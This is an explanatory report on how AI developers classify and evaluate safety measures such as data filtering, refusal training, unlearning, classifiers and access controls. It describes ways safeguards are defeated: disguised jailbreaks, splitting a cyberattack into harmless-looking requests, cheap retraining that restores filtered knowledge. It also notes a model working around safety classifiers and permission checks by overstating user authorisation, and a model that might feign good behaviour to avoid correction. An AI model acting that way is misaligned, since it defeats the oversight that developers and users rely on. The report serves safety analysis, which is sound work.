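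OpenAI's most recent wording differs again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) responds to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. In it, OpenAI writes about strengthening "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards" at every stage of training. Here monitoring and containment apply to a model that is still learning, though they usually sound like measures for a finished product. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* raises the question of whether the next Preparedness Framework will make the new measures permanent, so these categories may soon change.

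The table shows how each document classifies three common measures. An asterisk marks a classification inferred from the headings or the kind of measure.

| Document | Main categories | Refusal training | Data filtering | Classifiers and filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, safety framework | Security, deployment | Deployment | Not named in the lists of mitigations | Deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro card | Pre-training, post-training, product-level | Post-training* | Pre-training* | Product-level |
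| Anthropic, risk report, known weapons | ASL-2, ASL-3 | ASL-2 | No heading of its own | ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework appendix | Malicious users, misaligned model, security | Malicious users* | No heading of its own | Malicious users* |

### Refusing a biology request in three companies' documents

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all train their chat models to decline harmful requests, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, but their documents describe this training quite differently.

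Google DeepMind's framework classifies safety post-training as a deployment mitigation, but a stolen copy of the model would still refuse requests that the original refused until someone trained it to comply. A reader who took the word "deployment" literally would miss this. The mistake matters little if the thief is a skilled attacker, who would retrain the model anyway. It matters more for Gemma, Google's family of open models. Safety post-training is the measure on Google DeepMind's list that most obviously comes with the download, but Google doesn't run most copies of Gemma, so a reader might suppose that no deployment mitigation could apply to those copies.

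According to Anthropic's report, harmlessness training is part of the basic protection, and the company wants much more than this for its most capable models. This classification is useful because it indicates how far Anthropic trusts the measure, but it doesn't indicate where the measure works. A reader new to the subject couldn't tell from the label "ASL-2" that the training stays with copied weights, or from "ASL-3" that the real-time classifiers don't.

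xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes safety training to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alongside a fixed system prompt and filters on user input. It places refusals under abuse potential, a category of risk, and reports that the company's mitigations "curtail a majority of the risk". Because this statement covers all the mitigations together, readers cannot tell how much the training contributes. Someone who runs the same weights without xAI's prompt and filters could get noticeably less safe results.

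The training could be almost identical in all three cases. The labels don't show whether Gemini refuses such a request more or less reliably than Claude or Grok. To find out, a reader would need test results for each model with the other safeguards switched off.

### Why the categories differ

Developers give few reasons for their categories, so readers have to infer most explanations. When McDermid and colleagues compared early safety frameworks, definitions of risk controls seemed to differ more between companies than definitions of dangerous capabilities or methods of testing for them.

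Much of the difference probably comes from each document's purpose. Google is the best evidence, because its categories change from one document to the next. Its framework helps the company decide whether to release a model, so it groups together everything that makes release safer. Its model card follows the model through development. Its guide for cloud customers separates what Gemini does by default from filters that customers can't configure, a distinction they need to know when building a product. Differences between Google's framework and xAI's model card may therefore reflect the type of document more than the company.

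Threat models explain some of the remaining differences in how developers classify safeguards. A company worried mainly about malicious users can treat a trained refusal and an output filter as two obstacles to the same person. A company that also worries about the model itself needs a category for measures such as limiting the model's network access, and it has to decide how to classify training that shapes the model's own goals. OpenAI addresses this directly by separating safeguards against malicious users from those against a misaligned model, and Anthropic does so by arranging its safeguards by threat.

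A developer that releases a model's weights has a strong reason to distinguish the model's safeguards from those of the system around it, as DeepSeek did for R1 and OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A company that keeps its weights controls both the model and the system, so it can treat them as one defence. Weight release can't fully explain how developers classify safeguards, though, because Google releases Gemma's weights and still uses a framework that classifies safety training as a deployment measure.

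How a company sells its models may also affect how it classifies its safeguards. Anthropic lifts its classifiers for some vetted users, so it has to treat the classifiers as separable from the model. A developer with a single consumer app would have less need for that distinction.

The meaning of "downstream" depends on the writer's purpose. McDermid and colleagues use "downstream safety" to mean judging a product in the setting where people use it, such as a robot in a care home. Under that definition, almost everything a model developer does is upstream, including its filters. The Stanford index classifies a developer's distribution and product safeguards as downstream. A filter that Google runs on Gemini would therefore be upstream in the first scheme and downstream in the second.

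Grouping safeguards by a shared purpose can hide the possibility that they will fail together. McDermid and colleagues ask whether common mode failure, a safety engineering term for several parts failing in the same way at the same time, could help in assessing AI guardrails. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse biology requests and builds a classifier from a similar set of examples. An oddly worded request unlike the examples in either set might get past both. A reader who counts the refusal training and the classifier as two barriers on a list of deployment mitigations is assuming that they fail independently.

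## Measures applied in training: data filtering and post-training

A developer can choose a model's pretraining data, or train the model further after pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, treats these as complementary ways of building safety into a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the language model Beam, puts both under the heading "Safety Training". That grouping suits readers who want to know which safety measures come with a copy of the weights, but it hides a large difference in how much work it takes to undo each one.

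### How a developer filters training data

Filtering starts with a definition of what the model shouldn't learn. "Dangerous biology" is too vague for software to apply, so the developer needs examples. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from WMDP, a public collection of test questions and scientific papers that stand in for weapons-relevant knowledge. It includes 24,453 papers on worrying topics and 66,360 on general biology. Dangerous knowledge could also turn up in a lecture transcript or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite papers in those forms as further examples for the filter.

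Software then scores every document in the training set. Keyword matching takes the least computation. The team used a language model to extract 6,178 specialist terms from the worrying papers. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents, stayed in the training set without further checks.

A keyword list can't distinguish a paper on how a virus spreads between animals from a hospital leaflet that mentions the same virus. Some versions of the filter therefore passed the documents flagged by keywords to a classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, which estimated how likely each one was to be dangerous. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Because the classifier read only the flagged documents, the whole process added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

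Removing text shrinks the dataset, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice to ensure that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Developers can also remove parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored individual tokens, so an article on indoor farming could lose its remark about food poisoning and keep the rest. In one version, they replaced the unwanted tokens with a placeholder. In another, they left those tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them.

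Finally, the developer trains a model on the remaining data and tests it for the missing knowledge, ideally comparing it with a second model trained on the unfiltered data. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four options. Three other language models all answered about a third of the questions correctly without seeing the question. The team dropped those questions and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

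### Setting the threshold

Suppose a training set has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier scores each one from 0 to 1. The numbers below are made up, but the pattern is typical.

| Remove documents scoring above | Dangerous texts removed | Dangerous texts missed | Useful texts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 2 | 900 |

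Engineers describe the trade-off using recall, the share of dangerous texts that the filter catches, and precision, the share of removed texts that are dangerous. At a threshold of 0.9, recall is 60 per cent and precision is 75 per cent. At 0.1, recall rises to 98 per cent, but precision falls below 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 13 dangerous texts, but also another 750 useful ones.

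Whether that is a good trade-off depends on which texts they are. The 13 might include the only clear explanation of some difficult step. The 750 won't be a random sample, because the classifier removes whatever most resembles dangerous biology, so they could easily include most of the training set's material on vaccines.

The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used errs towards flagging too much rather than too little. In a test on about 30,300 labelled documents, of which roughly 10,800 were dangerous, it caught 98 per cent of the dangerous ones and missed around 190. Only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were dangerous, so it also flagged about 13,500 harmless ones. The same list removed a far smaller share of the real pretraining documents, because most web text is much less like dangerous biology than the test set was. With the classifier as a second check, a very low threshold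 of 0.0105 removed about 5 per cent of the documents in annealing, a late phase of pretraining on higher-quality text, and a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2 per cent.

A more precise filter eases the trade-off. Rathi and Radford removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens in test runs, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, filtering individual tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents.

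A classifier's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well it will filter training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, but it was too expensive to run over a whole training set, so the team used a much smaller classifier that was nearly as accurate. When they added the large model as a second check, the filter stopped working, and models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the synthetic documents it had used to test the classifiers differed from real training text. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore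 not shown that its filter makes the model safer.

### What the filters removed from the models

The main experiments are hard to compare because each used different models and a different stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, studies models trained on protein sequences rather than text, and its filter removed viral proteins from the training data.

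| Experiment | Model size (number of weights) | What the filter removed | Effect on the target knowledge | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents | From 36.3 to 24.4 per cent on the harder question format (guessing: 25) | From 44.9 to 43.2 per cent on a general knowledge test |
| Chen and colleagues | A "medium" size | Documents scoring above 0.939 | From 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (guessing: 25) | No significant drop |
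| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical documents, or medical tokens only | Close to guessing on two medical exams | A slight loss in biology when filtering by token |
| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins, in some runs with close relatives | Worse predictions about viral proteins, especially in larger models | Almost none on other proteins |

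Chen and colleagues report a 33 per cent reduction, measured relative to the score expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, so the raw score fell by only 2.9 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage will probably imagine a larger change. Filtering had little room to lower the score because the unfiltered model showed little knowledge of the subject.

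The filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments had a larger effect, and on the harder format it eliminated the model's advantage over guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered model still scored 35.4 per cent, compared with 43.0 for the unfiltered one. It may have picked up clues from the options or kept some of the knowledge. It is fair to call such a model ignorant compared with the unfiltered one, but less fair to call it ignorant in absolute terms.

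Rathi and Radford offer the best evidence on whether filtering will keep working as models grow. They estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. For their largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the filtered model with token filtering, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models got bigger. One filtered model also answered a question about bone cysts incorrectly, describing them as a type of bacteria.

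The language models whose sizes are known are all far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter. They found that small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter filtering threshold could compensate for these errors, but it made the models worse at everything else.

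For some subjects, also, no threshold is good enough. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same pathogen research can help with both vaccines and weapons, and that removing all of it would make a model much less useful in medicine. A model might also work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts, such as general chemistry and a technique from an unrelated field.

### How long filtering lasts

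The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that restoring the abilities its protein models lost to filtering would cost no more than about 80 dollars of computing, even for the largest model. It also estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already had suitable training text.

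The two teams disagree less than this suggests. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could almost certainly run thousands. They think the text would be harder to get, and note that WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. On this view, a filter lasts about as long as the missing material stays hard to find, and computing costs matter little. Nobody has measured how hard it would be to assemble dangerous material, as opposed to a harmless stand-in.

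The result also depends heavily on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about a billion weights. After training on just 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the model could predict such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood about three thousand times as much text. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team measured, since a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer questions about the facts. A developer that says its filter "resists" a certain amount of training should therefore name the test that the model still failed after that training.

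It isn't settled whether larger models are harder to retrain. The larger protein models needed more text, as a share of their pretraining data, to regain the lost ability, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, while the protein models all trained on the same amount.

### Teaching a model to refuse

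Post-training starts with a model that has already learned from its pretraining data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb or an explanation of how vaccines work. Much as in pretraining, the training software has the model predict each answer piece by piece and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. The model learns that a refusal usually follows a request for bomb-making instructions, but nothing in this procedure deletes what it learned about bombs in pretraining.

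In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers, people say which they prefer, and the developer turns their preferences into a score called a reward. Training changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more common. Nobody has to write an ideal answer for the model to copy, which helps with judgements that are difficult to write out as examples, such as how much detail about a toxin is too much. However, the model may learn whatever earns the reward, even if the raters wanted something else. The Frontier Model Forum mentions problems such as needlessly long answers and answers that appeal to the raters' biases. It also raises the possibility that a model could learn a goal its developer never intended, and then behave well during training to avoid correction.

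Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers increasingly have AI systems do some of the rating. Developers write principles for how the model should behave, and another model judges its answers against them. The Forum puts Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment in this group. The principles are a separate document, so someone who downloads the weights gets the behavior the principles produced but not their text.

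Developers usually combine these methods, sometimes indirectly. Beam's developers trained a separate version of their pretrained model for safety, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on data about the principles it should follow. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this version and another trained for capability then acted as teachers for the final model.

To tell whether refusal training has worked, a developer needs to measure both how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless. The Forum describes models that became so cautious that they refused ordinary medical questions. Good results on both measures apply only to requests like those tested, and a jailbreak may look quite different. The developer can add each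 newly discovered jailbreak to the training, but the Forum expects this to miss some new attacks and says the field lacks reliable ways to measure how well such training works overall.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from the model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training replaces the model's weights θ with θ − η∇L, where L is the model's error in predicting a text, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Gradient ascent uses θ + η∇L on texts about the unwanted subject, which makes the model worse at predicting them and, if used carelessly, worse at everything else too.

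Other methods work on the model's activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that texts on the unwanted subject produce activations close to a random pattern, while activations for other texts stay roughly as they were. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, similarly pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction.

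An unlearned model can initially perform worse than a filtered one and still recover almost as fast. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a model whose training data they had already filtered. Before any further training, the extra error on medical questions was nearly four times as large as with filtering alone. Yet the model needed only about 50% more text than the filter-only model to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern. Their RMU models began with a much higher error on medical text, but it dropped almost as soon as further training started, and the largest one needed one-thirteenth as much text to recover as a model trained without medical tokens.

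A low score on dangerous questions at release is weak evidence that the model no longer has the knowledge to answer them. To find out, a tester has to train the model further and see how quickly the score recovers.

### Knowledge the model never had

O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Further training only has to remove the wrapper to restore those abilities, but it has to teach a subject from the beginning if that subject was filtered out of the training data.

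The difference matters even when nobody is attacking the model. Companies often train open-weight models further on their own documents. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary text unrelated to biology, the circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. A company could therefore remove a circuit-breaking safeguard accidentally, and without noticing.

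Filtering works less well when a prompt or a search tool supplies the dangerous information. Circuit breaking helps in these cases. Models with it often failed to answer biology questions even when the answer was in the text they had just read. The two measures therefore address different weaknesses, and models with both did better across the range of attacks. None of the models resisted attacks in which O'Brien and colleagues combined further training with information in the prompt.

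This weakness of filtering could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give everyone a filtered model but connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts. Open-weight developers cannot control access by user in this way.

Filtering also seems to suit some harms much better than others. A model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and those facts come from a small part of its training data, whereas it needs no special facts to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. They hypothesise that filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge but not tendencies, and that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour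 to learn to avoid it.

A model could conceivably also need to know a subject in order to refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their largest models to refuse health questions while still answering general ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals elsewhere. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than recognising toxic text. But the model trained with whole medical documents removed refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. The developer's choice of filtering method before pretraining therefore affected how well the refusals worked later.

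### Cases between data and model

Classification by stage and classification by persistence differ most for training measures that are neither ordinary data filtering nor ordinary post-training.

A developer can mix examples of safe behaviour into pretraining data. The boundary between pretraining and post-training data is already blurred, since about a fifth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used for annealing consisted of instructions and answers, which developers normally use in post-training. If a developer added a thousand refusals to such a mixture, classification by stage would make this a pretraining data measure, and it would receive no credit as a post-training mitigation in Stanford's 2025 index. The same refusals could receive that credit if the developer used them after pretraining. Classification by persistence treats the two measures alike because both leave their effect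 in the weights.

Conditional training is a related pretraining measure. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the developer labels pretraining texts with special tags for quality and later uses the tags to steer the model's answers. The measure persists only in part, because the model's response to the tags is in the weights but whoever runs the model has to supply the tag for safe text. The model has also learned the harmful material, so Chen and colleagues warn that a jailbreak might bring it out.

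Developers can also write new training documents to influence a model's character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. The models behaved worse when trained on more synthetic documents about badly behaved AI, while more documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

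The measure Tice and colleagues used is data-level if classified by the stage at which it is applied. But it has the same purpose as much post-training, and its effect stays in the weights, so if measures are classified by persistence, it belongs with refusal training. An outsider who read only a developer's account of its post-training could miss one source of the model's good behaviour. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that work on pretraining data can't shape a model's tendencies, since adding good examples may improve behaviour a lot even if removing bad ones does little.

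Synthetic documents have been less successful at suppressing dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology texts to the annealing data, hoping to make their filtered models harder to retrain. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false texts often raised the models' scores on questions testing dangerous knowledge. They suspect that even false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

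The examples used for refusal training are hard to classify by stage. Collecting them and checking them for mistakes is data work, which a report with a separate data stage could list beside the biology filter, but training on them belongs under post-training. A developer could therefore describe the same safeguard twice, or omit it if each team assumed the other had covered it. Classification by persistence depends only on the result. The developer keeps the examples, while the refusal behavior they produced is distributed with the weights. In Beam's case, the safety data trained a teacher model, so some of the examples may never have been used to train the final model directly.

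Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with unlearning. They remove medical documents from the training data, then bring some of them back during pretraining for gradient ascent, taking one of these backwards steps after every 50 ordinary ones. Because this happens during pretraining, it belongs with filtering, although the method comes from unlearning. The effect also lasts longer than that of filtering or unlearning alone. Their largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, 20 times as much as after filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text in its pretraining. The method caused little loss in general ability.

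*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that keeps dangerous documents in the training data but confines what the model learns from them by updating only a reserved set of weights while the model reads them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero to remove the dangerous knowledge. The developer can also keep the complete model for trusted users and give everyone else the reduced one. Copies of the reduced model would retain the safeguard, but someone who stole the complete model would get the dangerous knowledge.

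## Measures applied in deployment: filters, monitoring and access limits

The measures a developer adds around a served model run on machines the developer controls, so someone who copies the weights can use the model without them. But the developer can change these measures without retraining the model, and can apply them only to some customers.

### One request through a served product

Suppose someone asks a deployed chat model how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Products differ in their checks, but a well-protected one might have all of the following.

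| Step | What it inspects | What it can stop | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identity, employer, location, past conduct | Access to the product or its riskier functions | The developer |
| System prompt | Nothing | Nothing directly, though it changes how the model answers | The developer in its own app, or a company that builds on the API |
| Input classifier | The request, sometimes with the earlier conversation | The request, before the model answers | The developer, sometimes only for vetted users |
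| Model | The whole conversation | Its own answer, by refusing | Nobody during the conversation, though a jailbreak may get past it |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model produces it | The rest of the answer | The developer, sometimes only for vetted users |
| Logging | Nothing (it keeps a record) | Nothing | The developer, or a customer whose contract rules out storage |
| Later review | Records of many conversations | Future use of the account | Whoever holds the records |

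The account check determines which version of the product a person can use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers watch for access from unexpected places and make it hard for one person to open several accounts. A clean account record doesn't show what the person will ask, so later steps examine the conversation.

The input classifier scores the request, and the software compares the score with a threshold the developer has set. If the score is above the threshold, the software can refuse, end the session, alert a human reviewer or pass the request to a different model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because of its training.

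If the model answers, an output classifier can check the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer when the estimate gets too high. By then, the user has already seen the earlier words. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One apparently complete jailbreak turned out to depend on that fault.

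Logging and review come too late to stop the answer, but they can reveal patterns that a single conversation doesn't, such as a project spread over several weeks. The developer can then close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. At Microsoft, according to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised employees look at flagged content when the automated system isn't confident enough. People may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow, and many users don't want strangers reading their conversations.

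Some business customers will soon hold the records themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 product announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes a system in which the customer stores the data in its own cloud and, by default, does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, which leaves Anthropic little to review afterwards. Once the system is running, the reviewers will normally work for the same organisation as the people they review.

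### How a classifier works

A classifier needs training examples of both what it should allow and what it should block. Sharma and colleagues started with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers on each topic. The team then used software to translate, reword and disguise them, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the subject and not just the phrasing. They added harmless requests to reduce false alarms, and fine-tuned language models on the combined examples to act as classifiers. To cover a new danger, the developer can add a topic to the list and generate more examples.

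Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. A cascade cuts the cost by running a cheap classifier on every conversation and a better one only on those the first flags. Many false alarms from the cheap classifier are acceptable because each one triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a later Anthropic system in which the cheap classifier is a probe on the model's activations. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by numbers it learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. If the score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange and produces a score of its own. The system then decides on a weighted sum:

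$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The guarded model has already calculated the activations it needs to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations.

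Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade in which a probe scores each request against two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold go through, those that score above the upper one trigger a safeguard, and a language model decides the cases in between.

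### What the developers measured

All three papers come from the companies that built the classifiers. The papers used different tests, so the rows in this table don't form a ranking.

| Source | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The guarded model refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, against 14 per cent without classifiers | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic | 23.7 per cent added to the cost of running the model |
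| Cunningham and colleagues | Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | The system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic | 3.5 per cent of the cost of the previous classifiers |
| Kramár and colleagues | Probe and language model together made fewer errors than the language model alone, in a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms | Included in the same measure | About one-fiftieth of the cost of the language model as classifier |

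The refusal figures for real traffic include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. The 0.05 per cent figure therefore means that the system would have wrongly refused at most one in 2,000 of all requests.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for finding one. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours searching, by the team's estimate, and none succeeded. But they were attacking an early prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the later version. The 95 per cent in the table comes from automated tests of the later version, so the paper does not report a single system that both withstood these human attackers and had a low refusal rate.

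The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent between the two Anthropic papers may overstate the improvement, although Cunningham and colleagues present it as a large one. When they ran classifiers of the older design themselves, those classifiers refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. An intermediate version without probes refused 0.036 per cent, slightly less than the final system. The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. If the previous classifiers used roughly as much as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new ones would add less than 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model.

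The one serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find. It produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked on all eight questions. Paid testers found none for the intermediate version either, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

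A commercial launch can be much more cautious than these trials. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05 per cent of requests, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. Still, it suggests that users of a new model may encounter these filters far more often than the research figures imply.

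### How filters fail

A classifier that sees only the request or only the answer can miss a harmful exchange. Anthropic's older design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers got past it by disguising the content so that neither looked dangerous on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, and testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt.

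Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one disguise and to 32 per cent with another. The large difference between the two worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find another disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

Filters also perform poorly on material unlike their training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where averaging over thousands of harmless lines can hide a few harmful ones. They redesigned the probes to look for the highest-scoring passages instead. This improved performance on long prompts but didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The team cites work arguing that such a reduction is extremely hard to achieve and may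 be impossible.

An attacker can also divide a project into parts that are each acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a 74-hour test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which never got a working cyberattack from Fable alone. But in ten sessions, the testers obtained harmless-looking pieces by never revealing what the pieces were for. In four of those sessions they got a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as much without Fable's help, so the practical gain may have been small. The classifiers applied their rules correctly throughout, because the rules allowed each request.

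Two filters protect better than one only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that a probe and a separate classifier differ more in this way than two separate classifiers do. On jailbreak attempts, the first pair's scores agreed less closely, even though all three filters had learned from the same kind of examples. The first pair also stopped more attacks.

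A model that works on its own for long periods may itself get round the controls. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that its newest model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Developers can limit the damage by restricting the files and networks a model can reach and by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

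### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on one model. Anthropic's system card describes them as configurations "sharing identical model weights", and the launch announcement calls them the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is open to the general public, while Mythos is limited to vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

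When classifiers flag a Fable user's request for help with hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company treats Fable's hacking ability as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. With those safeguards off, the same weights have the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic has released. In a test based on known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, they produced a complete working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5.

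Claude Security is a third product that uses the same Mythos 5.1 weights. It scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, and it is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. A customer without direct access to Mythos can therefore still use some of its capabilities through a tool with a narrow purpose.

Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. Fable's safeguards redirect requests about research biology to other models. Approved life scientists get Mythos with looser restrictions on professional research and, according to Anthropic, all other safeguards in place. The system card describes Mythos in one passage as having no safeguards and in another as relaxing only some of them. The first description seems to refer to the version Anthropic tested for capability,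 and the second to the version customers receive.

The risk of a single product can also change after release. On 7 August, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards on Fable 5, the previous version, which had been on sale since June. Anthropic presents this as a change to the safeguards alone. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. The aim was to stop interrupting people who ask ordinary health questions, and most of the requests no longer passed on are probably harmless. But the product's strongest model now answers many biology questions that it previously wouldn't have, and an assessment from June would not cover them.

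The number of interventions can also fall because the rules have changed. The cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 should interrupt users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60 per cent less often per session than the earlier ones on Fable 5. Anthropic attributes this partly to greater precision and partly to a decision to let Fable look for flaws in software. The percentage doesn't separate the two effects, and only the greater precision is an improvement in the classifier.

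### Why developers rely on deployment measures

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations" than on limiting a model's capabilities. The reason it gave was that developers could implement and assess these mitigations more reliably. The term seems to refer to the classifiers, monitoring and access controls described here, most of which are in place from the day of release.

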